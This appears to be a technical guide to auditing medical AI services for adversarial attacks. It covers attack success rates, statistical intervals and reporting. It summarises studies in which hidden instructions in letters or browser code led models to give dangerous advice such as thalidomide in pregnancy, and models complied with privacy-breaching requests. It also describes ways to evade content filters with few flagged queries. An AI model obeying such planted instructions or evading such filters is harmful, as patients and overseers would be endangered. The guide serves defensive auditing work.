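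None of the 30 controls had as large an effect as the sickle cell attack. In the other cases, between 10% and 63% of the controls had at least as large an effect as the attack, although doctors on the team had picked these cases as especially interesting. Many successful attacks may therefore reveal fragile answers that almost any edit of that length could change. Thirty controls are also too few to test several cases at once. Dividing the usual 5% significance threshold among four cases leaves 1.25% for each, and a test needs at least 80 controls to reach that.

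Ness and colleagues attacked seven models by adding details to 1,181 questions. After five attempts per question, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still performed about as well as the average human test-taker, who scores 76.6%. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the study's lesson about explanations is more lasting. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 changed its answer, 10–20% of the explanations mentioned none of the added details, and most left out at least one. A tester who wants to know which detail misled a model should remove the added details one at a time rather than rely on the model's explanation.

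### A wider automated search

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave the attacking software more kinds of edit in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They call their method dynamic red-teaming, after the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail. They tested 16 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedGemma, and DeepSeek-R1. The commercial models all date from 2024 or 2025 and have newer successors.

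Each model was tested on 100 MedQA questions that it had previously answered correctly. In each round, a program built on o3 applied one or more of six edits to the original question. The search stopped at the first wrong answer or after five rounds.

| Edit | What it does | Correct option stays the same? | Clinical plausibility, as rated by Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer negation** | Replaces the correct option with "none of the options" | No | Low |
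| **Question inversion** | Asks which treatments are not the best | No | Low |
| **Choice expansion** | Adds more wrong options | Yes | Low |
| **Narrative distraction** | Adds irrelevant sentences, for example about a relative's illness | Yes | Medium |
| **Cognitive bait** | Adds sentences that favour a wrong option, such as colleagues' opinions | Yes | High |
| **Physiological impossibility** | Makes a measurement impossible and adds an option that says so | No | High |

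The median model got 94% of these questions wrong after the edits, and the most robust, o4-mini, got 69% wrong. An audit can't treat these figures as attack success rates, because three of the six edits change which option is correct. Question inversion, which caused the most errors on average (60%), also makes the task harder, because the model fails unless it lists every wrong option.

Some of the edited questions were also faulty. Two physicians checked 100 examples of each of three kinds of edit and accepted 97% of the impossible measurements, 96% of the inversions and 86% of the expanded lists. The search stops when the model disagrees with the answer key, and a badly written question makes disagreement more likely. Faulty questions could therefore be more common among the successful attacks than among all the edits, so clinicians should check the successful attacks as well as a random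 sample of edits.

The second part of the study is closer to the triage service. It used 192 cases from HealthBench, a collection of open-ended health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The attacking model picked a criterion that the target had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and made one edit to the conversation, using only distraction, bait or an impossible measurement. After the edits, the six best models failed the chosen criterion in 76% of cases on average. Physicians judged 92–97% of the edits valid, depending on the type of edit.

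This is stronger evidence of a weakness, but the figure comes from one answer to each edited prompt. Ordinary variation in the answers may explain some of the failures, although the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Harmless control edits like those in MedFuzz would help to separate this variation from the weakness.

In a separate test of bias, Pan and colleagues added a single sentence to the notes in 415 clinical scenarios, for example to say that a senior doctor favoured another treatment. This changed the models' answers in 81% of cases. Changes to the patient's identity, emotional tone or language each altered about 24% of answers. Many of the scenarios have no agreed correct answer, so a changed answer isn't always an error. But a referral letter could easily contain such a sentence, so it is a good edit to try on the triage service. The researchers also made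 81 requests that would breach privacy law. The models complied with 86% of them, and with 67% when instructed to follow the law.

Running the search on 100 exam questions cost $8 to $12 in fees, so an auditor could afford to repeat it for every new version of a service.

The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* found that only 11 of 33 robustness studies used exchanges that could plausibly occur in a clinic. It classed MedFuzz and an earlier version of Pan and colleagues' study as implausible because they involve deliberate misrepresentation. That is a fair reason not to use their failure rates to predict everyday errors, but a security test has to include deliberate misrepresentation. The test's edits are realistic enough if the attacker could put them in the record and a clinician reading them wouldn't notice anything odd.

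### Instructions hidden in the input

Prompt injection relies on planted instructions and doesn't require a misleading medical detail. The user may type the instruction (direct injection), or it may arrive in something else the model reads, such as a referral letter or a web page (indirect injection). *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* notes that attackers can also hide instructions in images, file metadata or invisible characters. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to get around a model's safeguards with role-play or unusual phrasing.

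Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) attacked language models on three medical tasks with real patient data and found both open-source and proprietary models vulnerable. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how often prompt injection made models give a specific piece of dangerous advice. Their 12 scenarios ranged from recommending ginseng for high blood pressure to recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Each simulated conversation had six turns. In half the conversations, software added hidden instructions at the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment. Some instructions used the patient's details to make an unsuitable product seem reasonable, while others supplied invented guidelines or research.

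The main experiment used three small, inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Three runs per scenario, both with and without injection, produced 216 conversations. The widely quoted success rate of 94.4% covers only the 108 conversations with injection, 102 of which led to the unsafe recommendation at the next turn. Only 4 of the 108 control conversations did. The unsafe advice persisted to the last turn in 75 of the 108 injected conversations.

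For the most dangerous scenarios, the paper reports 33 successes in 36 conversations. But its table lists five such scenarios with nine injected conversations each, which makes 45. The results for individual scenarios imply 42 successes in 45, so this count appears to have been swapped with the one for the next category down. The two rates are 92% and 93%, so the conclusion stays the same.

Claude 3 Haiku was the only one of the three models to resist at all. It gave unsafe advice in 30 of 36 conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide all three times. In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, this time using code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message. The attack succeeded in all five conversations with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but in none of the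 15 controls. Five trials per model give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Even when all five succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 100%. The makers of all six models have since released newer ones.

The models tested were general-purpose, and finished clinical products may add their own instructions and filters. The browser attack also assumes an attacker who can alter a patient's messages in the browser, and who could therefore probably alter the answers on the screen without involving the model. Injection is more useful to an attacker who can only contribute a document. Someone who sends a referral letter to the triage service normally can't control its advice, but a hidden instruction in the letter might let them do so.

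An auditor can test each source of text the service reads, including the message, the record and any uploaded letter or image. To check whether the model follows instructions from a source, the auditor can hide a harmless one there, such as a request to include a particular word. The auditor then tests for the harmful outcome with three versions of the letter: the original, one with a hidden instruction, and one with false medical content but no instruction. The third version is necessary because relying on an invented guideline is a different weakness from following a hidden instruction, and the two may need different fixes.

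*Multi model assurance analysis* (2025) tested models on 300 simulated patient descriptions that each contained one fabricated detail. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) seems to describe the same research and reports that models repeated or elaborated on false details in up to 83% of cases. A cautionary instruction reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it.

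### Questionnaires and codes

Some services take tick-box answers, measurements or diagnosis codes instead of prose. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a system that chooses each question based on earlier answers and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu trained it on 50 items from a US health survey, such as age, smoking and difficulty walking.

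Six attack methods changed 33% to 65% of the model's correct predictions, averaged over seven limits on how far each answer could be altered. The loosest limit allowed any answer to become any other. Under the tightest, 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the rates were 18% to 37%. But a yes-or-no answer can only be at one end of that scale or the other, so changing it by 0.1 makes no sense. The attacks also used the model's gradients, so an ordinary customer couldn't run them directly.

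The study's most useful idea is a check that the altered answers remain medically possible. It has 247 rules, one of which allows pregnancy only in women aged 15 to 50. When an edit breaks a rule, a program looks for a nearby set of answers that satisfies every rule. Liu reports a success rate of 97.6%, which means that 41 of the 42 combinations of attack method and limit passed an initial check of permitted ranges, not that 97.6% of altered questionnaires passed. Some of the example rules concern blood glucose and blood pressure, which aren't among the questionnaire's 50 items, and the paper reports no review by clinicians.

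Altered answers can be possible and still describe a different patient. In one of Liu's examples, an attack lowers a 25-year-old's body mass index from 35 (obese) to 18 (underweight). The program rejects this and changes the figure to 22.5, a healthy weight. A person with that index may have a different risk of dying from the original person, so a different prediction could be correct.

An audit needs to use only changes to the input that leave the correct answer the same. It could allow differences that might arise when two honest people record the same patient's data, such as a rounded weight or a different diagnosis code that professional coders would also accept for the same notes. If an attacker lies about a serious illness, no model can be expected to recover the truth from the false answers, so the defence has to be a check against other records.

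Structured inputs often have few enough possible changes that a black-box tester can try them all. With 50 yes-or-no answers, there are 50 ways to change one and 1,225 ways to change two. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, 1,275 queries cover every such change for one patient. If none of them alters the prediction, the tester has proved that the prediction for that patient withstands any one or two changes. A search through edited images can't normally prove this. Testing three changes as well takes another 19,600 queries.

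### Running the audit

For the triage service, an audit could follow these steps:

1. **Fix the harmful outcome.** For example, the service tells a patient who needs an ambulance to rest at home.
2. **Write the clean cases.** Clinicians write 100 messages with matching records and agree on the correct advice. The auditor sends each case several times and attacks those for which the service is usually right.
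3. **Generate the edits.** A language model varies each case within the permitted list. It sees the service's replies only if the threat model allows the attacker to see them.
4. **Check the edits.** Clinicians who haven't seen the service's replies decide whether the correct advice is still the same.
5. **Repeat.** The auditor sends the clean case, the edited case and a harmless control edit 20 times each, always in a fresh session.
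6. **Grade.** Two clinicians judge the answers without knowing which version produced them, and a third settles disagreements.

As with images, the repeats in step 5 have to be new runs, because the answers from the search include failures that occurred by chance. If the service holds conversations, each run should be a whole conversation, because bad advice may appear late or disappear when the patient asks about safety.

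Specifying one harmful outcome in advance also prevents a high average score from hiding a severe failure. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 690 clinical scenarios for the company John Snow Labs. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario.

### Checking an automated grader

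The triage audit produces 100 × 3 × 20 = 6,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, one clinician would need 200 hours to read them all, and having two clinicians each read every answer would take 400 hours in total. Most large studies therefore use a language model to grade the answers and have people check a sample.

Automated grading is more accurate on a narrow question with a clear criterion than in a general search for errors. Pan and colleagues' grader, GPT-4.1, matched the physicians' verdict on whether HealthBench answers met a criterion for 189 of 197 answers. The two physicians had disagreed with each other on only 10. But the study's detector for invented or incorrect medical statements was right on 81.9% of 260 test cases.

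Feier and colleagues used GPT-5 as the grader, although it was also one of the models they tested. Human reviewers checked 760 answers, about 10% of the total, including all the high-risk ones. Most of their corrections concerned safety-critical cases such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. The grader had given too much credit to kindly worded answers that left out an essential safety step. In the triage audit, the grader must catch warm, reassuring messages that fail to mention an ambulance.

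Even a fairly accurate grader can distort the result when harmful answers are rare. Suppose that it catches 90% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity), and that it marks 8% of all answers as harmful. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which Pan and colleagues applied to their error detector, estimates the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

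The corrected estimate here is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5%. If the acceptance criterion were 5%, the service would fail on the grader's uncorrected 8% and pass on the corrected estimate.

The correction is reliable only if the two accuracy figures are, so clinicians have to measure them on this service's own answers. If 3.5% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 200 would contain only about seven harmful ones, too few to measure sensitivity well. Clinicians should therefore read many of the answers the grader marked as harmful and a large random sample of those it passed, then weight each group by its share of all answers. They should also measure the grader's accuracy separately for clean and edited cases, because an attack that changes the tone of the service's answers could also mislead the grader.

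## Which attack success rates matter

Suppose an auditor tests the imaginary skin-lesion service on 320 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. The service detects 300 and misses 20. The auditor then attacks the pictures of the 300 detected melanomas, changing each colour value by at most 2 steps and sending at most 1,000 queries per picture. The service's answer changes to "benign" for 12 of them.

The attack success rate (ASR) is 12 out of 300, or 4.0%. Another tester might count all 32 melanomas that the service now misses, divide by 320 and report 10.0%. The robustness claim allows 5%, so the service would pass at 4.0% but fail at 10.0%. The 4.0% figure applies only because the claim specifies melanomas that the service "first classified correctly". Other choices can change the figure just as much.

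### Which cases to count

Let a be the share of cases that the service gets right without an attack, and S the attack success rate over those cases. If the cases that were already wrong stay wrong under attack, the failure rate over all cases is (1 − a) + aS. In the example, a is 300/320, so the failure rate is 0.0625 + 0.0375 = 0.10. The term 1 − a is the ordinary error rate, so most of these failures are errors that the service makes without an attack.

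In the digital tests of their camera stickers, Oda and Takemoto counted failures over all images, including those the models misclassified without a sticker. Random dot patterns therefore "succeeded" on 15.3% to 25.4% of images, but ordinary errors account for more than half of that rate on every model. The dots had a small effect of their own, raising the error rate by 2 percentage points on VGG-16 and by 11 on EfficientNet-B1.

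Counting all cases can also hide an attack's effect. SkiniveMD misread 25% of ordinary moles through the bare lens but only 15% through one of the stickers, because the sticker changed some wrong answers to correct ones.

Studies of language models have a similar problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines a well-known comparison of jailbreaks in which 31% to 52% of the "harmful" prompts, depending on the model, succeeded without a jailbreak. Many of those prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on adult dating apps, so answering them wasn't a safety failure.

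Counting only initially correct cases can also hide poor detection. A service that detected only the 30 most obvious melanomas out of 320 might lose none of them under attack, so its ASR would be 0% even though it missed 290 cancers. The auditor should therefore also report sensitivity before and during the attack. In the example, it falls from 93.8% (300 of 320) to 90.0% (288 of 320). When comparing two versions of a service, the auditor should include a rate over the cases that both versions detected, because each may detect different melanomas.

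### Which wrong answers to count

Missed disease and false alarms need separate attack success rates. The ResNet-18 sticker attack on DermoApp succeeded for 51 of 67 initially correct melanomas and 1 of 46 moles. Pooling these results gives 52 of 113, or 46%, which describes neither group. If the test set had contained ten moles for every melanoma, the pooled rate would have been about 9% for the same app and sticker.

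When a product can give many answers, the auditor also has to decide which errors matter. A melanoma mislabeled as "basal cell carcinoma", another skin cancer, should still lead to a referral, but one mislabeled as "vascular lesion", which is usually harmless, may not. The auditor can group the labels by what happens to the patient next and count an attack as successful only if it moves the answer to a different group.

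The definition of success also affects which attacks look good. Oda and Takemoto counted any wrong label as a success, and only 43 of their 3,015 test images showed vascular lesions. An attack that made a model label every image a vascular lesion would score 98.6%. They suggest that this partly explains why their patterns pushed so many images into that class. The pattern made on ResNet-18 caused VGG-16 to label 75% to 87% of the images in each of the other classes as vascular lesions. An attacker who wants to hide melanomas only needs to change the labels of melanoma images, and one who wants false melanoma diagnoses can't use an attack that produces vascular lesion labels.

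For services that answer in words, the ASR also depends on how bad an answer must be to count as a success. *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (2025) recommends a five-point scale from full refusal to full compliance with a harmful request. Scores of 4 and 5 count as successes, but a 3, which means an ambiguous mixture of the two, does not. Moving that cutoff by one point would change the ASR even if the model stayed the same.

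### Which attack and which budget

Suppose the auditor split the 1,000 queries equally between two attacks. One changed the answer on 8 of the 300 melanomas and the other on 7, with 3 in common. The two attacks had an average success rate of 2.5%, and the better one reached 2.7%, but at least one attack succeeded on 12 melanomas, or 4.0%. An attacker who can try both needs only one to work, so 4.0% is the relevant figure for a security claim.

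Picking the best attack after seeing the results can overstate its success rate when there are few cases. The 11 stickers misled SkiniveMD on 25% to 88% of the melanomas it had initially read correctly, with an average of 65%. There were only eight such melanomas, so each one changed the rate by 12.5 points, and the best sticker's 88% was probably partly due to chance. The auditor can avoid this bias by choosing the attack on one set of cases and measuring its success rate on another.

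Every ASR also belongs to a particular perturbation limit and query limit. The table shows how invented results for the skin-lesion service might look.

| Largest change per colour value | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 3 of 300 (1.0%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 33 of 300 (11.0%) |
| 4 steps | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 48 of 300 (16.0%) | 105 of 300 (35.0%) |

A maker could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of 1%, and a critic could truthfully cite 35%. The threat model determines which cell the acceptance criterion applies to. The other cells show how quickly protection disappears if the attacker is stronger than the threat model specifies.

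*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict such a table. The study combined four medical image collections, seven models, seven attacks and five perturbation limits into 3,500 configurations. ASR barely correlated with three measures of how much the attack had changed the image (the strongest correlation for either family of models was 0.17, where 1 is perfect). Raising the perturbation limit from 2 steps to 32 increased the black-box ASR for one family only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

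Ordinary errors probably explain much of this flat curve. The researchers used models trained on everyday photographs, without further training on the medical tasks, and counted every misclassified image as a successful attack. A model that can't do the task will get most images wrong whatever the limit on edit size. The study is therefore weak evidence that the size of an edit doesn't matter. In the background attack by Ghosh and colleagues, tightening the limit from 16 steps to 4 lowered the scores on both Gemini and MedVLM-R1.

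Curl and colleagues make a stronger case for reporting image quality beside ASR, since two attacks with the same rate can differ greatly in how visible they are. Their three measures of image change agreed closely, so one is probably enough.

### Queries that raise an alarm

A simple query budget treats all queries as equal, although some are more likely to expose the attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied filters that block malware or sexual images. An upload that the filter blocks may get the sender's account suspended, so it costs the attacker more than one that passes. They express the attacker's cost as

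cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

In tests on ImageNet photographs, a filter would have flagged about half or more of the queries in every existing attack. HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries to bring the typical change down to 8 steps, and the filter would have flagged 1,789 of them. RayS, another decision-based attack, needed 328 queries, of which 244 would have been flagged.

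An attacker can have fewer queries flagged by making more queries overall. Many decision-based attacks use a binary search to find the point where the filter's answer changes. With 1,000 possible positions, this takes about 10 queries, about half of them flagged. The attacker could instead start from an image that passes the filter and move towards the forbidden one in small steps. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, a version of RayS that searched this way needed 79 flagged queries to reach a typical change of 32 steps, compared with 172 for the original.

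Later papers criticise this way of counting queries for opposite reasons. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that ordinary queries also add up, since some of these stealthy attacks send millions of ordinary queries for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. Both objections support Debenedetti and colleagues' recommendation to report the two counts separately, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

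The auditor has to find out which queries attract attention at a clinical service, because it doesn't suspend customers for uploading melanomas. If a radiologist immediately reviews every film that the chest X-ray service labels "collapsed lung", each failed attempt to hide a collapsed lung shows the radiologist another copy of the same film. When the billing clinic tries to invent a disease, its failed attempts return "no finding", which may not prompt anyone to look. Hiding a disease could therefore be riskier for the attacker than inventing one, even if both take the same number of queries. Near-identical uploads and unreadable files might raise alarms in either case. The threat model could allow 1,000 queries and 10 alarms per film, and the auditor would stop the attack when it reached either limit.

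### How precise the rate is

The 4.0% comes from a sample of melanomas, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* recommends the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest textbook formula when successes are rare. For an observed rate p in n cases, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

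where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 successes in 300, the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. The top of the interval is above the 5% limit, so this test isn't enough if the maker carries the burden of proof.

Finding no successful attacks doesn't prove that the attack success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no successes in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero successes in 300 cases are therefore consistent with a true rate of about 1%, and zero in 59 with a true rate of about 5%.

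The number of cases needed depends mostly on how close the result is to the limit. At an observed rate of 4%, the auditor would need about 1,800 melanomas to bring the top of the interval to 5%. At 2%, about 200 would be enough. A small test can therefore show that a fairly robust product meets the limit, but the maker of a product that barely meets it may not find enough confirmed melanomas.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but photographs of the same patient are not, so ten of them provide less information than photographs of ten patients. The interval also accounts only for chance in the choice of cases, not for other sources of error such as a weak attack or a wrong biopsy label.

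Success rates for subgroups have much wider intervals. Suppose 30 of the 300 melanomas came from an older type of camera and the attack succeeded on 3 of them. The rate is 10%, with an interval from 3.5% to 25.6%. For the other 270 melanomas it is 3.3%, with an interval from 1.8% to 6.2%. The older camera may be more vulnerable, but the auditor needs more pictures from it to be sure. If the parties care about a particular hospital, skin tone or type of equipment, they should collect enough cases from it at the start.

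### Attackers who try again

An attacker may keep trying after a failure. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 4% and K = 20, the chance is about 56%. The interval for p, from 2.3% to 6.9%, gives an interval of roughly 37% to 76% for the chance of at least one success in 20 tries.

This calculation suits a fraudster who has pictures from 20 different patients and needs only one to work. It can be badly wrong for 20 tries on the same picture, because some pictures are much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed on 4% of melanoma pictures and never on the rest, so 20 tries per picture succeed on the same 4% as one try.

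*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the cases in between. It lets the chance of success vary from case to case according to a beta distribution, a curve over values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average chance of success is α/(α + β). The share of cases that survive N tries is the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for every j from 0 to N − 1.

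With α = 0.4 and β = 9.6, the average is again 4%, but most cases are very hard to attack and a few are easy. The table compares the three assumptions.

| How vulnerability varies between cases | 1 try | 20 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases equally vulnerable | 4% | 56% | Almost 100% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.4, β = 9.6 | 4% | 37% | 71% |
| 4% always fail, 96% never do | 4% | 4% | 4% |

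An auditor who attacks each case only once can't tell these situations apart, but can estimate the spread by attacking each case several times from different random starting points. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per harmful request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They tested language models, so the way success rates rise with more tries may differ for medical images.

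The best attack can also change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues found that one jailbreak against GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first try but more often after 15 tries. An audit that allows only one try could therefore miss the method that a persistent attacker would choose.

Comparing the success rates of two attacks is misleading when one gets more tries than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one got a single response. A request with only a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. In their own experiment, repeating each unmodified request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers highly random, produced at least one harmful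 answer for 83% of the requests.

The random-change control in an audit should get as many tries as the attack. If the attack may test 1,000 edited versions of a picture, the control should test 1,000 random changes of the same size and use the same rule for confirming a success.

Some attackers need the same edit to work every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if every attempt succeeds. Suppose a drug trial sends each film to the service five times and investigates any disagreement. An edit that fools the service on 90% of readings would almost always fool it at least once, but would fool it on all five readings only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

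Independence can also fail because one event affects many cases. For example, a sticker on a clinic's camera can cause errors in many patients' pictures at once. Repeated attempts may not be independent either, because attackers may learn from their failures and improve, or lose their account after a few tries.

### The model's answer and the clinician's decision

When a clinician reads the service's answer, the patient may be safe even if the model is wrong. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) tested a breast cancer model and human readers on mammograms altered by image generators trained to remove cancers from some images and insert them into others.

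Before the attack, the model correctly classified 44 images with cancer and 319 without. After the attack, it called 42 of the 44 cancer images negative (95.5%) and 209 of the 319 cancer-free images positive (65.5%). The study's headline success rate of 69.1% combines the two groups (251 of 363), so it mostly reflects false positives.

These images were forgeries rather than adversarial examples, so the model's new answer may have been correct for the altered image. The model's AUROC was 0.94 on the forged images, measured against their new labels, and 0.82 on the real images, measured against their own. The percentages therefore can't be used as attack success rates for small edits that leave the correct diagnosis unchanged.

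Five breast-imaging specialists then labelled 436 images, half of them forged, as real, fake or uncertain. They recognised 29% to 71% of the forgeries, and experience gave no clear advantage. The reader with the lowest rate had 14 years of experience, and the one with the highest had 7. After studying 100 pairs of real and forged images, the readers judged a new set. Two recognised more forgeries than before, one recognised fewer, and two hardly changed.

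Even the best reader would struggle to find rare forgeries, because that reader also failed to recognise about 6% of the real images as real. If one image in 10,000 were forged, a 6% false-alarm rate would produce roughly 850 false alarms for every forgery caught.

The readers didn't diagnose anything, so the study doesn't show how often an attack would change a clinician's decision. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the share of forgeries that readers missed wouldn't give that figure either, because a reader might miss a forgery and still disagree with the model, or notice something odd and follow the model anyway.

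*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* offers a better design for measuring decisions. Ten radiologists read the same 720 mammogram examinations and judged whether each breast had a malignancy. The researchers blurred each examination by a different amount for each radiologist to measure how image changes affected diagnosis. An auditor could use adversarial edits instead of blur and show the service's answer beside each image. Each clinician would see either the original or the edited version of a case, without knowing which, and edited images would be rare enough that nobody expected them.

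Suppose clinicians overrule the service on 9 of the 12 melanomas that it wrongly classified as benign. The attack then changes the final decision in 3 of 300 cases, or 1.0%, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.9%. The auditor should report both this figure and the model's 4.0% attack success rate, because a hospital could later use the same service to sort pictures before any clinician sees them. When an app advises patients directly or an insurer pays automatically, the model's answer is the final decision.

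### Setting an acceptance criterion

How high an ASR the parties can accept depends on the severity of the wrong answer, the number of cases an attacker can reach (exposure) and the chance that somebody notices in time (detectability). For one kind of harm, the expected number of harmful errors in a year is

H = N × q × S × (1 − d)

where N is the number of cases within the attacker's reach, q the share that attackers alter, S the ASR, and d the chance that someone catches the error before it causes harm. The largest acceptable ASR is then H_max/[N × q × (1 − d)], where H_max is the number of such errors that the parties will tolerate. The more severe the harm, the lower they should set H_max.

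Suppose a group of clinics photographs 2,000 melanomas a year, attackers alter 1% of the pictures, and clinicians catch half of the resulting errors. An ASR of 4% then leads to 0.4 missed melanomas a year. If the clinics will tolerate only 0.1, the ASR must be 1% or less. But if attackers alter only one picture in 10,000, the formula gives a limit of 100%, so any service would pass. Nobody has good evidence for q, the share of pictures that attackers alter, so regulators could make a criterion that depends on it as strict or as lenient as they like.

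A more useful criterion assumes that the attack takes place. For example, an intruder might alter 50 pictures of melanomas in a hospital archive. If clinicians catch half the errors and the hospital will tolerate one missed cancer from such an attack, the highest acceptable attack success rate is 1/(50 × 0.5), or 4%. The hospital still has to decide how many missed cancers it will tolerate, but it doesn't have to guess how often intruders attack.

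For fraud, the parties can ask whether the attack is profitable. Suppose a false pneumonia diagnosis earns the billing clinic $200. At an ASR of 4%, the clinic gains an average of $8 per film and spends $1.50 on 1,000 queries, at the price Guo and colleagues paid. The query fee alone would make the attack unprofitable only if the ASR fell below 0.75%. If the attack also raised 10 alarms per film, and each alarm cost the clinic an average of $1 through the risk of losing its account, the total cost would be $11.50 and the attack would lose money. Better monitoring could therefore deter fraud as much as a more robust model could, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who wants to hurt someone and doesn't care about the cost.

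The parties could also weight each kind of error and set a limit on the weighted total. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests the medical advice of language models, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Suppose the attack on the skin-lesion service also makes it call 15% of benign lesions melanoma. The missed melanomas contribute 0.04 × 24 = 0.96 to the total. The false alarms contribute more, 1.2, if the parties consider them moderate harms, but only 0.15 if they consider them mild. The researchers chose their weights because these kept the ranking of models stable, so they aren't estimates of how much patients suffer.

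Auditors still have good reason to look hardest at missed disease. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests. Those errors occurred without an attacker, so auditors shouldn't use the percentage to set a weight for an audit.

Combining different security tests into one score can also hide a model's vulnerability to attack. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, uses a score that adds together resistance to two attacks, protection of training data and the accuracy of the model's stated probabilities, so a model that protects its training data well can make up for being easy to fool. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, calculated the score correctly in all 36 of their runs,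 so others can probably reproduce it. But Eniolade notes that nobody has independently validated the weights and thresholds, so the pass mark could still be in the wrong place.

This evidence doesn't support a universal pass mark, because none of these studies links an ASR to an amount of patient harm, and the ASR depends on the cases, goals, attacks and budgets. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue more generally that robustness has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which performance must stay stable and under which changes. They expect clinical decisions to need tighter tolerances than less risky uses, but they don't propose a number. The 5% in the skin-lesion example is only an illustration. A maker who proposes 5% should explain which attack it assumes, how many patients that attack could reach and who would notice.

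### The minimum set of results

The table gives the fewest results a reader would need to judge the skin-lesion service. The figures are invented. The attacks use 2 steps and 1,000 queries per picture, and the intervals are 95% Wilson.

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| **ASR for missed disease** | 12 of 300 melanomas (4.0%, interval 2.3–6.9%) |
| **ASR for false alarms** | 45 of 300 benign lesions (15.0%, interval 11.4–19.5%) |
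| **ASR at other budgets** | 1.0% of melanomas at 100 queries, 11.0% at 10,000 |
| **Accuracy without an attack** | 300 of 320 melanomas (93.8%), 300 of 375 benign lesions (80.0%) |
| **Subgroups** | Older cameras: 3 of 30 melanomas (10.0%, interval 3.5–25.6%) |
| **Random changes, same size and number of tries** | 1 of 300 melanomas (0.3%, interval 0.1–1.9%) |

The random changes succeeded on far fewer melanomas than the attack did, so the 4.0% reflects the attack's search rather than a model that fails after any small change. If random changes had succeeded on 10 of the 300, the service would have an ordinary reliability problem, which the maker would need to fix even if no one ever attacked the service.

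## Reporting the result, repairing the weakness and testing again

A regulator who reads that an attack succeeded on 4.0% of melanomas can't judge the figure without knowing how the auditor got it. The report should contain enough detail for another team to repeat the work. The example entries below continue the invented audit of the skin-lesion service.

| Part of the report | Example entry |
|---|---|
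| **System version** | Version 3.2, with a hash of the weights file from the maker, tested 2–20 March |
| **Endpoint settings** | Normal upload route, PNG files, scores to two decimal places, cutoff at 0.5, learning switched off, auditor exempt from the upload limit |
| **Threat model** | A customer who sees the score and wants "benign" for a melanoma |
| **Budgets** | 2 steps per colour value and 1,000 queries per picture, not counting repeats to confirm a success |
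| **Attacks and seeds** | Each attack's code version, settings, share of the queries and random seed |
| **Cases excluded** | 20 of 320 melanomas, which the service missed before the attack |
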